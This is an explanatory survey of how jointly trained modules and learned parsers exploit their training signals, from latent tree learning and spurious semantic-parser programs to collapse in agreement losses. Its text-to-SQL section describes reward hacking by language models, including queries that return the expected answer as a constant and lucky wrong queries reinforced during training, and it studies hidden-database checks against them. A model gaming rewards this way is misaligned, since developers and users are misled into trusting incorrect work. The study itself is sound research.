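In the second experiment, a semantic parser helped a classifier decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy was 84.8% without a parser, 85.7% with a fixed pretrained parser, 85.4% with straight-through and 86.3% with SPIGOT. SPIGOT's lead over the fixed parser was 0.6 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,821 test sentences. This gap could easily be due to chance, because when *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* later tested SPIGOT on the same kind of reviews, without any labelled parses, the standard deviation over three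 runs was 1.1 percentage points.

A jointly trained system can also include parts that are not themselves trained. *Learning Pipelines with Limited Data and Domain Knowledge* describes Nuts&Bolts, a system that parses physics problems from textbooks using existing code, pretrained models and hand-written rules. Training the whole system jointly worked better than connecting its parts in a simple pipeline.

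### Useful adaptation or loss of the assigned job?

Joint training made the syntactic parser slightly worse at syntax. In the pipeline, it found the correct head for 92.9% of words. This fell to 92.5% with SPIGOT and 91.8% with straight-through, even though the parser still had its own loss on labelled trees. The number of wrong heads rose by about 6% with SPIGOT and about 15% with straight-through.

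Peng and colleagues then compared the pipeline's trees with SPIGOT's on 1,692 development sentences that had both kinds of label.

| Sentences | System | Correct syntactic heads | Semantic F1 (DM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tree (1,011) | Pipeline | 97.4% | 94.0 |
| Same tree (1,011) | SPIGOT | 97.4% | 94.3 |
| Different tree (681) | Pipeline | 91.3% | 88.1 |
| Different tree (681) | SPIGOT | 89.6% | 89.2 |

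Where the trees differed, the syntax got worse but the semantic parse got better. This suggests that at least some of the "errors" were useful to the semantic parser. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these sentences were also harder and left more room for improvement, and the semantic parser improved a little even when its input tree was identical. Giving the jointly trained semantic parser the pipeline's trees would show how much the changed trees contributed.

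The changes partly support the idea that the parser adapted usefully. In 17.6% of them, the word's new head was one of its semantic heads, as when "Anna" moves from "wants" to "sleep". In another 10.9%, the new head was one of the word's semantic dependents, and in 12.8%, SPIGOT removed a syntactic arc that ran in the opposite direction to a semantic one. Together these make up about 41% of the changes. Some of the others may have been needed to keep the tree valid. Peng and colleagues do not report how often random changes would fall into the same categories.

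Whether the parser has adapted or stopped doing its assigned job depends on who else uses the tree. If only the semantic parser uses it, a tree that puts related words next to each other is a better interface, but for a linguist or a grammar checker the same tree contains more mistakes. The damage here was small, probably because the labelled syntactic trees kept the parser close to its original job. Training without those labels constrains the parser much less.

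### Parsers trained on the end task alone

In latent tree learning, a parser trains only on the loss of the task that uses its trees. Most of this work uses constituency trees, which group neighbouring words into phrases. A conventional tree for the earlier sentence is (Anna (wants (to sleep))). A left-branching tree adds one word at a time, as in (((Anna wants) to) sleep), and a balanced tree splits the sentence evenly, as in ((Anna wants) (to sleep)). A second module, the composition function, combines the word vectors in the order given by the tree until one vector represents the whole sentence.

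Several such systems had matched or beaten systems with conventional parsers, which raised the possibility that they had discovered a better grammar. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, examined the trees that two of these systems produced. RL-SPINN trains its parser with REINFORCE, and ST-Gumbel uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

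They trained each model five times. Agreement between runs is the F1 score between their trees. The last column compares the trees with the Penn Treebank, a large collection of newspaper sentences parsed by linguists.

| Source of trees | Task accuracy (%) | Agreement between runs | Match with treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser trained on labelled trees | 68.1 | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.0 |
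| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 92.7 | 13.2 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 32.6 | 21.3 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 100.0 | 21.3 |

ST-Gumbel had the highest accuracy, but its trees were no more similar to the linguists' trees than random trees were. ST-Gumbel's trees were shallow and joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, whether or not those words formed a phrase. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees help because each word passes through fewer steps before reaching the final vector. ST-Gumbel followed some regular patterns, such as joining "not" to the word after it, but it handled words like "the" and "with" inconsistently.

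RL-SPINN's runs agreed closely because nearly all its trees were left-branching. A parser can produce such trees without looking at the words, by combining what it has whenever it can. The system then works much like an ordinary network that reads from left to right. This is a shortcut, since the composition function learns the task and the parser does nothing useful. High agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a parser has found real structure.

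The accuracy on random trees explains why training did not correct this. Random trees gave 68.0% and trees from a conventional parser gave 68.2%, so training on the end loss created almost no pressure toward correct trees. The composition function also received information about word order from a small network that first processed the sentence in both directions. Without that network, random trees scored 66.2% and conventional ones 67.6%, so correct structure mattered somewhat more.

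### ListOps and the coadaptation problem

The parsers might have failed because the task did not need correct trees, or because the training methods could not find them. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) introduced a task designed to separate these explanations. Each example is a nested arithmetic expression such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]. The inner list gives 4, so the answer is the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, which is 9. With the correct tree, a model only has to handle one list at a time. A model that reads from left to right has to remember every list still open, and numbers in these expressions are on average almost ten levels deep in the tree.

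A composition function given the correct trees reached 98.7% accuracy. An ordinary sequential network, the LSTM, reached 74.4%, but the best runs of RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel reached only 64.8% and 61.0%. Agreement between runs was 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for ST-Gumbel, compared with 30.1 for random trees. Correct trees would clearly have reduced the loss here, so the failure came from the training methods.

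Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, attribute the failure largely to coadaptation, a problem identified in earlier work. The composition function learns faster than the parser because its gradients are less noisy. If the untrained parser happens to favour left-branching trees, the composition function soon becomes good at those. When the parser later produces a better tree, the composition function has had little training on trees like it and gives a worse answer, so the loss trains the parser to avoid the better tree.

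To prevent this, Havrylov and colleagues gave the modules separate parameters and changed how the parser learns in two ways.

- **Baseline.** They compare the loss from a sampled tree with the loss from the parser's current best guess for the same expression. A good tree for a hard expression then no longer looks bad just because the expression is hard.
- **Pace.** They use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, to update the parser up to 15 times on the same samples while limiting how far its probabilities can move. This helps it keep up with the composition function.

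Average accuracy over five runs was 99.2% with both changes, 64.0% with the new baseline alone, and 67.5% with PPO and a simpler baseline, although one run with that last setup reached 96.0%. Accuracy fell to 64.7% when the modules shared parameters. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also mattered. Using Adam, a popular alternative, reduced the average to 73.0%.

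Other designs have solved ListOps too. *Ordered Memory* (2019) reports 99.9% accuracy, with trees that matched the correct ones perfectly, in all three runs. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) keeps several candidate trees instead of just one. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, this raised accuracy to 86.7%, from 37.9% for a Gumbel-softmax model.

SPIGOT itself may be a poor choice when there are no labels for the hidden structure. *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* tested it on artificial data divided into ten groups, each with its own rule for the answer. The models had to learn the groups from the answers alone. Recovery, scored from 0 to 100, measures how well the learned groups match the true ones.

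| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recovery of groups |
|---|---|---|
| True groups supplied | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| Softmax mixture | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| Straight-through | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| SPIGOT | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| SPIGOT-CE | 83.5 | 94.9 |

SPIGOT-CE takes its gradient step from the model's probabilities instead of its single choice, and uses a different loss to train on the guessed label. The softmax mixture gave more correct answers than straight-through but recovered the groups less well. Choosing a method by final accuracy alone would therefore favour a model that had partly blended the groups.

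### Does better training find grammar in real sentences?

Havrylov and colleagues' model solved ListOps but did not learn grammatical trees for ordinary language. It reached 70.7% accuracy on the sentence-comparison task that Williams and colleagues had used, slightly above ST-Gumbel, but its parser had no strong preference for any grammar and mostly produced nearly balanced trees. Two of its four runs on that task ended with left-branching trees, perhaps because the settings that gave the best accuracy turned off some protections against coadaptation.

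*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) found that simple trees without syntax, such as balanced ones, gave better results than conventional or learned trees. It seems that better optimisation can find the right structure only when that structure improves performance on the task, and in many language tasks it hardly does.

Evidence from larger language models is mixed on whether correct trees help. In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026), models that received parses as extra input improved only when the parses were good, and random or scrambled trees made them worse. However, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) found that models with one billion parameters gained from symbols marking phrases, but also from "pause" tokens, which contain no information about the parse. Some of the benefit of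 supplied trees may come from giving the model extra positions in which to compute.

A different loss can make the parser more likely to learn grammar. DIORA, a model from 2019, learns trees by predicting each word from the rest of the sentence. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) reports that DIORA's trees score an F1 of 55.7 against the Penn Treebank, compared with 16.5 for trees that always branch to the right, and that its score varies by only about 0.5 between runs. But when Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three other designs three times each on about 100 million tokens of English, all of them produced noticeably different structures from run to run.

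Kemal and Lieck's own model has to compress a sentence into one vector and then reconstruct the sentence from it. They tested it on an artificial grammar with sentences of two to eight tokens. Between 1% and 100% of its parses were grammatically valid, depending only on the random seed. The runs that parsed best were poor at reconstruction, so performance on the training task was little help in judging which runs to trust.

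They therefore trained many models and kept the one-third whose parses most often matched those of the others. They had these models vote on each phrase, then trained a new model on the winning trees. On average, 93% of its parses were valid, compared with 42% for the best simple rule. The selection used no correct trees, although Kemal and Lieck chose how many models to keep after seeing scores based on correct trees. The method also assumes that failed models disagree with one another. RL-SPINN's runs failed in the same way and agreed almost completely, so a vote among them would have chosen left-branching trees.

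## Why can a semantic parser reach right answers by wrong programs?

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, like the semantic dependency graphs described earlier. Many parsers instead produce a program, such as a database query, which an executor runs to return an answer.

Training data that pairs sentences with programs is expensive because only experts can write the programs. Answers are cheaper to collect, since anyone who can read a table can look up who won a race. Engineers therefore often train the parser from answers alone. The parser generates a program, the executor runs it, and the loss depends only on whether the result is right. No gradient passes back through a database, so SPIGOT and other methods that need a differentiable next module do not apply. Training instead uses the probabilities of whole programs, as in the expected-cost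 and REINFORCE methods.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, call a program consistent if it returns the right answer, and spurious if it does so without expressing the meaning of the question. In their example, a table lists an athlete's races, and the answer to "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is Thailand. One spurious program returns the venue of the race with the longest time. Another takes the year in the last row, subtracts 1 and returns the venue for that year. Both return Thailand by coincidence. A similar problem, known as a reasoning shortcut, occurs when a model predicts concepts instead of programs.

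### How training reinforces the wrong program

Suppose a table lists a team's scores in three games, in order of play, as 1, 2 and 3. The question is "What was the score in the last game?" and the answer is 3. Three programs return 3, and a parser early in training gives them the following probabilities.

| Program | Result | Probability | Share of the total | Result if the scores are 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
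| Last score | 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Highest score | 3 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Number of games | 3 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 3 |

The other 0.83 of the probability belongs to programs with different results.

A common training objective is the marginal likelihood, the total probability P of all programs that return the right answer. Here P is 0.17. Training maximises log P, and the derivative with respect to the parser's score for a consistent program k is

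∂ log P/∂θₖ = pₖ/P − pₖ

The first term is the program's share of the total. The derivatives are about 0.10 for the last score, 0.49 for the highest score and 0.24 for the number of games. All three programs become more probable, but the wrong program that started out most probable gains the most. After one gradient step of size 1, "highest score" is about 7.4 times as probable as the correct program, up from 5 times.

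The loss cannot correct this, because all three programs return the right answer on this table. If the scores are reordered to 3, 1, 2, both wrong programs fail, because the last score is now 2.

Real tasks have far more spurious programs. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, trained parsers to follow instructions such as telling a man in a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue. The training data included everyone's final position but not the program. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right final arrangement, and almost none of them expressed the instruction's meaning.

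### Marginal likelihood and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else maximises P itself, summed over the training examples. In the game example, the derivatives for the three programs are 0.017, 0.083 and 0.042, which are the earlier derivatives multiplied by 0.17. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the wrong program in the same proportions.

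The two methods weight examples differently. Marginal likelihood divides the gradient by P, so a question that the parser almost never answers correctly still has a substantial gradient. With reinforcement learning, the gradient for a question with P = 0.001 is tiny. This difference matters early in training, when P is small for nearly every question.

Guu and colleagues identify two further problems, the first of which is search. One of their domains has more than 10¹⁵ possible programs, so training can use only the few that a search finds. The usual beam search relies on the parser's current probabilities, so it tends to find short spurious programs first and may never find the correct one, which then receives no reinforcement. They address this by keeping some partial programs at random.

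The second problem remains even if the search finds every program. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the gradient weight. Guu and colleagues therefore flatten the weights:

qᵦ(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

where q(z) is a program's share under marginal likelihood and the sum covers the consistent programs that the search found. Setting β = 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and β = 0 makes them equal.

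The table compares these weights in three domains, which involve mixing chemicals, arranging shapes and moving people. It gives the percentage of examples in which the parser reached the right final state after five instructions. All versions used the randomised beam search.

| Gradient weights | Chemicals | Shapes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
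| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Equal (β = 0) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Marginal likelihood did far better than reinforcement learning in this comparison. But standard REINFORCE with some random exploration reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9% in a separate test, so reinforcement learning can work if it explores enough. Equal weights helped considerably on the task with people but hurt on the task with shapes, where there is only one way to refer to an object and presumably fewer spurious programs.

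Equal weights do not remove the ambiguity. In the game example, the two wrong programs would still get two-thirds of the weight. Guu and colleagues point out that other examples can help, because the correct reading of "yellow hat" is the same in every example that mentions one, while the spurious readings vary and their gradients may cancel out. This should work less well if the coincidence is common. If most of the training tables listed scores in ascending order, "highest score" would give the right answer nearly every time.

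On one training example, a parser trained with marginal likelihood and ordinary beam search assigned a probability of 0.887 to a spurious program that picked out a person by position. The parser trained with Guu and colleagues' method spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones. The first parser had the higher expected reward on this example, so choosing between the two by reward would have selected the worse parser. On test examples, the first parser referred to people only by position and never by the colour of their hats or shirts.

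### Testing programs on altered tables

Pasupat and Liang used altered tables to remove spurious programs before training. They worked with questions about Wikipedia tables, in five steps.

1. Find every program up to a certain size that returns the right answer. There were about 25,000 per question on average.
2. Create 30 altered tables by resampling the cells in each column.
3. Run the programs on these tables and group together those that give the same answers on all of them. This left an average of 1,237 groups per question.
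4. Choose the five tables that best separate the groups, and ask crowd workers to answer the question on each one.
5. Discard the programs that disagree with the workers.

Step 4 minimises the uncertainty that would remain after the workers have answered:

H = (1/N) Σₜ nₜ log₂ nₜ

where N is the number of groups and nₜ is the number that would give the set of answers t. In the game example, the three programs start with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The table 3, 1, 2 separates the last score from the other two programs, but not those two from each other, which leaves 0.67 bits. The shorter table 3, 1 leaves none, because the last score is 1, the highest is 3 and the number of games is 2. It is therefore the better choice when nobody knows in advance which program is correct.

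To test the method, Pasupat and Liang wrote correct programs by hand for 252 questions. When those programs supplied the answers on the altered tables, the method removed 98.3% of spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable. On the 177 questions for which at least two workers had agreed about the original table, their answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of questions and only the correct programs for another 9%. On the remaining questions, the method removed 92.1% of spurious programs.

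Allowing one disagreement per program reduced the share of questions left without any programs to 3%, but the method then removed only 78% of spurious programs. Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the filtered programs, so these figures do not show how much filtering would improve its accuracy.

How the tables are altered also limits which wrong programs they can expose. Pasupat and Liang kept sorted columns sorted, presumably so that dates would stay in order. A column of scores 1, 2, 3 could then never become 3, 1, 2, so the highest score would also be the last score in every altered table.

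### Turning programs back into sentences

Another way to detect a wrong program is to compare it with the question. *Semantic Parsing with Dual Learning* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) adds a generator that turns programs into sentences, and trains it with the parser in two loops. The method resembles the speech chain, with sentences and programs in place of recordings and transcripts.

In the loop that starts from a sentence x, the parser proposes several programs. Each program y receives the reward

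r = α·V(y) + (1 − α)·log p(x | y)

V(y) is 1 if the program is well formed and 0 otherwise. The second part measures the probability the generator assigns to the original sentence given the program. Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, makes programs with higher rewards more likely, and the generator learns to recover the sentence from each program. The other loop starts from a program and uses a language model to score the intermediate sentence. After both loops, the modules train on some correctly labelled pairs.

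Dual learning raised accuracy on questions about flights from 85.7% to 88.6%, or to 89.1% with extra programs made by altering existing ones. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues kept the labels for half of a dataset covering eight subjects and treated the rest as unpaired sentences and programs. A parser trained only on the labelled half reached 65.4%. Dual learning on the same half raised this to 70.9%, and adding the unpaired data raised it to 72.9%, so most of the gain came from reusing the labelled data.

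Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *StructVAE*, use a similar loop but treat the program as a hidden variable. The parser proposes a program z for the sentence x, and a reconstruction model predicts the sentence from it. A third model, the prior, estimates how natural the program is. The reward for a sampled program is

log p(x | z) − λ(log q(z | x) − log p(z)) − b(x)

where q(z | x) is the parser's probability for the program and p(z) is the prior's. The baseline b(x) depends on how unusual the sentence is, because an unusual sentence is hard to reconstruct from any program. The prior penalises strange programs, much as the language-model penalty in *EAT* penalised misspelt transcripts. Yin and colleagues report that extra unlabelled sentences improved on purely supervised training for both flight questions and Python code.

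A round trip from question to program and back can catch the spurious programs in the game example. If the parser outputs "highest score", a generator trained on correct program-question pairs would probably produce "What was the highest score?" and give the original question about the last game a low probability. This works even when the spurious and correct programs both return 3, because the round trip does not use the answer.

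But a round trip misses several other kinds of wrong program.

- **Swapped meanings.** The parser exchanges "highest" and "last" and the generator changes them back, as with "heat" and "feet" in the speech chain.
- **Missing details.** If nearly every question about scores concerns the last game, the parser can leave out "last" and the generator can guess it.
- **Extra conditions.** The parser adds a condition that the question did not contain, and the generator learns to ignore it.

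Checking the answers could expose these errors on tables where they change the result, so the two methods complement each other. Labelled pairs also help, as they did in the speech chain. Cao and colleagues write that without them the two models would get worse after pretraining, especially if they had started with little labelled data.

They also found that adding unlabelled data did not steadily improve accuracy when only 30% of the examples had labels. They suspect the two models can converge on programs that lose part of a complex sentence's meaning but still earn high rewards. They did not inspect the programs to confirm this.

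### Execution rewards in text-to-SQL

Large language models now do much of this work by translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their training data usually pairs each question with a correct query, called the reference query. Engineers still tend to reward the result, because a question can be answered correctly by many different queries. The usual reward is 1 if the model's query and the reference query return the same result on one database, and 0 otherwise.

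*DualSQL* (2026) points out that a widely used way of comparing query results ignores duplicate rows and row order, so it accepts some wrong results. A stricter comparison fixes this, but it cannot detect a wrong query that happens to return exactly the right rows.

Estimates of how often this happens vary. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) checked 21 systems on Spider, a standard set of questions, by running their queries on several databases. Testing on the original database alone overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, examined eight published systems on Spider and found that between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that passed on the original database failed on another one. These percentages are upper limits on how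 many of the passing queries were wrong, because some failures came from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found a much higher rate during training. They used VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. It found such a database for an average of 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward. The rate stayed between 28.8% and 38.4% over 300 training steps and did not fall as the model improved.

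The figure may be higher partly because VeriEQL searches for any database on which the queries give different results, including databases that would rarely occur in practice. But it may also miss errors, because it cannot handle some queries and runs out of time on others.

In one of Zhu, Jin and colleagues' examples, the reference query averages the total prices of a customer's orders, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. Both give the same result because each of that customer's orders contains only one item.

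Zhu, Jin and colleagues reduce the reward only from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL finds a difference, because VeriEQL can make mistakes. Whether this discourages the query depends on the model's other attempts, because group-based reinforcement learning compares each reward with the group's average. If four attempts receive 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.9 and the refuted queries become less likely. If they receive 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the average is 0.45 and training still reinforces the refuted query.

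The experiment combined an equivalence check with penalties for ignoring background information supplied with the question. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points on two versions of a benchmark, to 91.4% and 93.8%, but the experiment did not measure their separate effects. Accuracy was also judged by comparing query results on a single database, so some of the queries counted as correct may be spurious too.

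Giving partial credit would not solve the problem. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes rewards for matching some of the result's columns and cells, or for resembling the text of the reference query. These help because an all-or-nothing reward gives a small mistake the same score as nonsense. In an example from *Reward Blindness* (2026), a query whose only error is writing "Female" where the database uses "F" gets the same zero as an invented query. But when Rai and colleagues tried partial credit on wrong queries, the average reward rose from 0.30 to about 0.65.

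### Hidden databases as a remedy

Rai and colleagues build altered tables into the reward. The model explores one database while writing its query. The training system then runs the finished query on that database and on hidden altered copies, usually two. The strict reward is 1 only if the result matches the reference on all of them. A softer version requires a match on the original, and the reward is then the share of altered copies that match, so a query that matches on the original but fails on one of two copies gets 0.5.

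In one example, a model had to count the customers who had bought groceries, but it counted their orders instead. Each customer in the original database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In an altered copy of the database, the correct count was 12, but the model's query returned 15.

Pasupat and Liang needed people to answer each question on five altered tables. Here, running the reference query gives the answers automatically, so the check is practical to use throughout training.

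Rai and colleagues tested the rewards on 1,302 artificial questions about shops. They wrote correct queries, queries with realistic bugs, and hacks, such as queries that return the expected answer as a constant. The table gives the percentage of wrong queries that earned the full reward.

| Check | Queries with bugs | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original database, ignoring duplicate rows | 37.5 | 54.1 |
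| Original database, strict comparison | 29.5 | 54.1 |
| Original and hidden copies, strict comparison | 16.8 | 1.9 |

The hidden copies rejected none of the 2,847 correct queries. Most of the surviving bugs were missed because the random copies had not changed the relevant part of the data. Copies chosen with knowledge of the bugs reduced the figure to 1.5%, but engineers do not usually know in advance which bugs a model will produce.

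A larger database catches ordinary mistakes but not hacks. When the database had 150 customers instead of 50, only 7.8% of the queries with bugs passed, fewer than with the hidden copies. But every query that returned the answer as a constant still passed, because the model could see the database used for grading.

The hidden-copy reward graded queries better but did not clearly produce a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with each reward, using the softer version of the hidden-copy reward. On new questions, 8.4% of the queries from the model trained with the hidden-copy reward were correct on the original database and four test copies, compared with 11.7% for the single-database reward. This difference varied so much between runs that either reward could be the better one. On Spider, the hidden-copy reward did 1.6 percentage points better,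 which was also within the variation between runs.

This is probably because the two rewards disagreed on only about 5–7% of the model's attempts. On a set of harder questions, where lucky queries were common, the single-database reward did appear to reinforce them. Lucky queries rose from 58.8% to 72.9% of all attempts during training with that reward, but stayed at about 53% with the strict hidden-copy reward. However, each reward was tested in one run, and the hidden copies again did not improve accuracy on new questions. The model was also very weak, so a stronger one might make better use of the more accurate reward.

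Testing on hidden databases also depends on the reference query being right, because the same query supplies the expected answer on every copy. Zhu, Jin and colleagues had experts check about 2,500 examples from a popular training set and found errors in 52.1% of the reference queries. Training on the original data lowered their base model's scores on the two benchmark versions by 7.0 and 5.0 percentage points. Training on the corrected examples raised them by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even with far fewer examples.

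## Why can two modules satisfy an agreement loss by discarding information?

A round trip that starts from speech or a question usually ends by comparing the result with the original recording or sentence, which training cannot change. Other consistency losses compare the outputs of two modules directly, and training can change both. This allows collapse, in which the modules agree only because their outputs have lost the information they should carry.

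### A small example

Suppose one module receives a signal x and another receives a noisy copy, y = x + noise. The signal and the noise are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. One module multiplies x by a, the other multiplies y by b, and the loss is the mean squared difference between their outputs:

L = mean of (a·x − b·y)² = (a − b)² + 0.25·b²

The 0.25·b² comes from the noise, which the module that receives x has no way to match.

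If the designers want both modules to copy their inputs, the right solution is a = b = 1, with a loss of 0.25. But a = b = 0.1 has a loss of only 0.0025, and a = b = 0 has a loss of zero. Starting from the right solution, 100 gradient descent steps of size 0.1 shrink a to about 0.10 and b to about 0.09.

Without the noise, the loss would be (a − b)², which is already zero at a = b = 1, so training would change nothing. Training shrinks the modules' outputs because the noise keeps them from matching, and smaller outputs reduce the mismatch.

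Shrinking an output does not necessarily lose information. At a = b = 0.1, a later module could recover everything by multiplying by ten. All the information is lost when a and b reach zero, but rounding errors or noise added later may swamp the signal well before then.

A 1998 paper on document reading describes a collapse of the same form. The network turned each character image into 84 numbers and compared them with a stored list of 84 numbers for each possible character. The loss was the squared distance between the network's output and the correct character's list. If training could also change the stored lists, they could all become identical, and the network could output that one list for every image. The loss would then be zero even though the network ignored its input.

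### How collapse develops during training

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, deliberately built image classifiers with this weakness. The classifiers learned a vector for each image and each class label, and the loss was the squared distance between an image's vector and its label's vector. On handwritten digits and on small photographs, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, even on the training images, while the loss kept falling. The label vectors were moving closer together, which made the classes harder to tell apart.

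To explain this pattern, Yao and colleagues analysed a simpler model in which training moves the vectors directly, with no network. Most images belong to a single class, but a fraction r are ambiguous, and the loss pulls them towards every label at once. An ambiguous image therefore comes to rest at v̄, the average of all the labels. A label comes to rest at the average of the images that pull on it. Of these, a share 1 − r sit at the label's own position vᵢ, and a share r sit at v̄:

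vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

For any r above zero, this holds only if vᵢ = v̄ for every label, so all the labels end up at the same point. When r = 0, the labels stay apart, just as a and b stay at 1 without noise.

Images approach their labels at a rate γ, which depends on the step size. The labels approach one another at a rate of about γr, where r is the fraction of images that are ambiguous. If r is 5%, this collapse is about 20 times slower than the initial learning, so a short training run might end before anyone notices it.

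### Remedies that change the loss

The simplest remedy is a fixed target. In the small example, holding a at 1 and training only b gives b = 0.8 and a loss of 0.2. The multiplier b is below 1 because y contains noise, so scaling y down slightly gives the best estimate of x. The 1998 network also used fixed targets. Its designers set each character's list by hand, as a small stylised picture of the character.

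Fixed targets require someone to know what the output should be. Contrastive losses avoid this by also comparing wrong pairs, such as the signal from one example and the noisy copy from another. At a = b = 1, the mean squared distance is 0.25 for right pairs and 2.25 for wrong ones. A simple contrastive loss is

L = log(1 + exp(d₊ − d₋))

where d₊ is the squared distance for a right pair and d₋ for a wrong one. With those two typical distances, the loss is about 0.13. If both modules output a constant, both distances are zero and the loss rises to 0.69, so collapse no longer pays.

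In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) use a contrastive loss in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of what a camera will show next instead of predicting every pixel. Their general objective rewards accurate prediction and high entropy, meaning that the representations are spread out. Entropy is hard to measure directly, so in practice they train the model to give a low probability to representations from other examples in the same batch. They point out that a representation can keep all the information and still mix up the underlying quantities, which is a different problem from collapse.

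A variance penalty, which doesn't need wrong pairs, raises the loss if an output varies too little across examples. In the small example, requiring both outputs to have a variance of 1 gives a = 1, b ≈ 0.89 and a loss of about 0.21. The modules can no longer lower the loss by shrinking their outputs, so the outputs have to agree more closely. Real outputs contain many numbers, and a module could satisfy this penalty by repeating one useful number many times. Some methods therefore also penalise correlations between the numbers, or push the whole distribution of outputs towards a chosen shape, such as a Gaussian.

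### Stop-gradient and the predictor

Stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant in the backward pass, so no gradient flows through it. This changes the updates but not the value of the loss. Methods that use stop-gradient usually add a predictor, a small network on one side of the comparison.

BYOL, a method for learning from unlabelled images, has this design. *Ladder Siamese Network* (Yoshihashi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2022) describes how BYOL makes two altered versions of one image and computes a representation of each, yᵃ and yᵇ. A slowly updated copy of the network computes yᵇ. The loss is |q(yᵃ) − yᵇ|², where q is the predictor.

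A change to the small example shows why the predictor matters. Let both modules use the same multiplier w, and let the predictor multiply the noisy side by p. The loss is then the mean of (w·x − p·w·y)². With a stop-gradient on w·x, the derivative with respect to w is

p·w·(2.5p − 2)

Without a predictor, p stays at 1 and the derivative is 0.5w, so w shrinks to zero. A trainable predictor moves towards its best value, p = 0.8, where the derivative is zero and w stops shrinking. If w and p both start at 1, they both settle at 0.8. Without the stop-gradient, the loss at p = 0.8 is 0.2w², which still falls as w shrinks. In this example, neither the predictor nor the stop-gradient alone keeps w from shrinking to zero.

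The collapsed solution is still there, since w = 0 gives zero loss. Training just has no reason to move towards it.

Yao and colleagues prove something similar for their model with ambiguous images. Adding a linear projection W, which serves as the predictor, does not prevent collapse by itself. If a stop-gradient is also added, the labels can converge to different values. In the directions where they differ, applying W twice multiplies a vector by 1 − r, so the projection compensates for the ambiguity much as p compensates for the noise.

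On handwritten digits, the stop-gradient kept accuracy high and prevented the labels from converging. The loss no longer fell to the very low values seen during collapse. This result comes from a single run of 200 passes through the data, and Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses could still occur.

### Complete and partial collapse

In complete collapse, every input produces the same output. In partial collapse, the outputs lose only some of the distinctions between inputs. For example, two labels might merge while the others stay distinct, or the 100 numbers in a representation might always rise and fall together and so carry no more information than one number. Both kinds of collapse lose information, whereas swapping the names of two concepts does not. A related failure occurs in systems with a router, which may send nearly every input to the same few modules.

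Researchers often measure how many directions a representation uses with its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread. Equal spread in ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

Complete collapse is fairly easy to rule out. Yoshihashi and colleagues point out that if one layer of a network outputs a constant, every later layer must too. So if the final output varies, no earlier layer has collapsed completely. They note that this argument does not cover partial collapse, so the final output can look normal while an earlier layer has lost most of its information.

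### A penalty in the wrong place

*SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this situation in LeWorldModel, a JEPA for control tasks. Its encoder turns an image into a representation H, and a projector turns H into an output Z. A penalty called SIGReg pushes the distribution of Z towards a Gaussian, which should prevent collapse.

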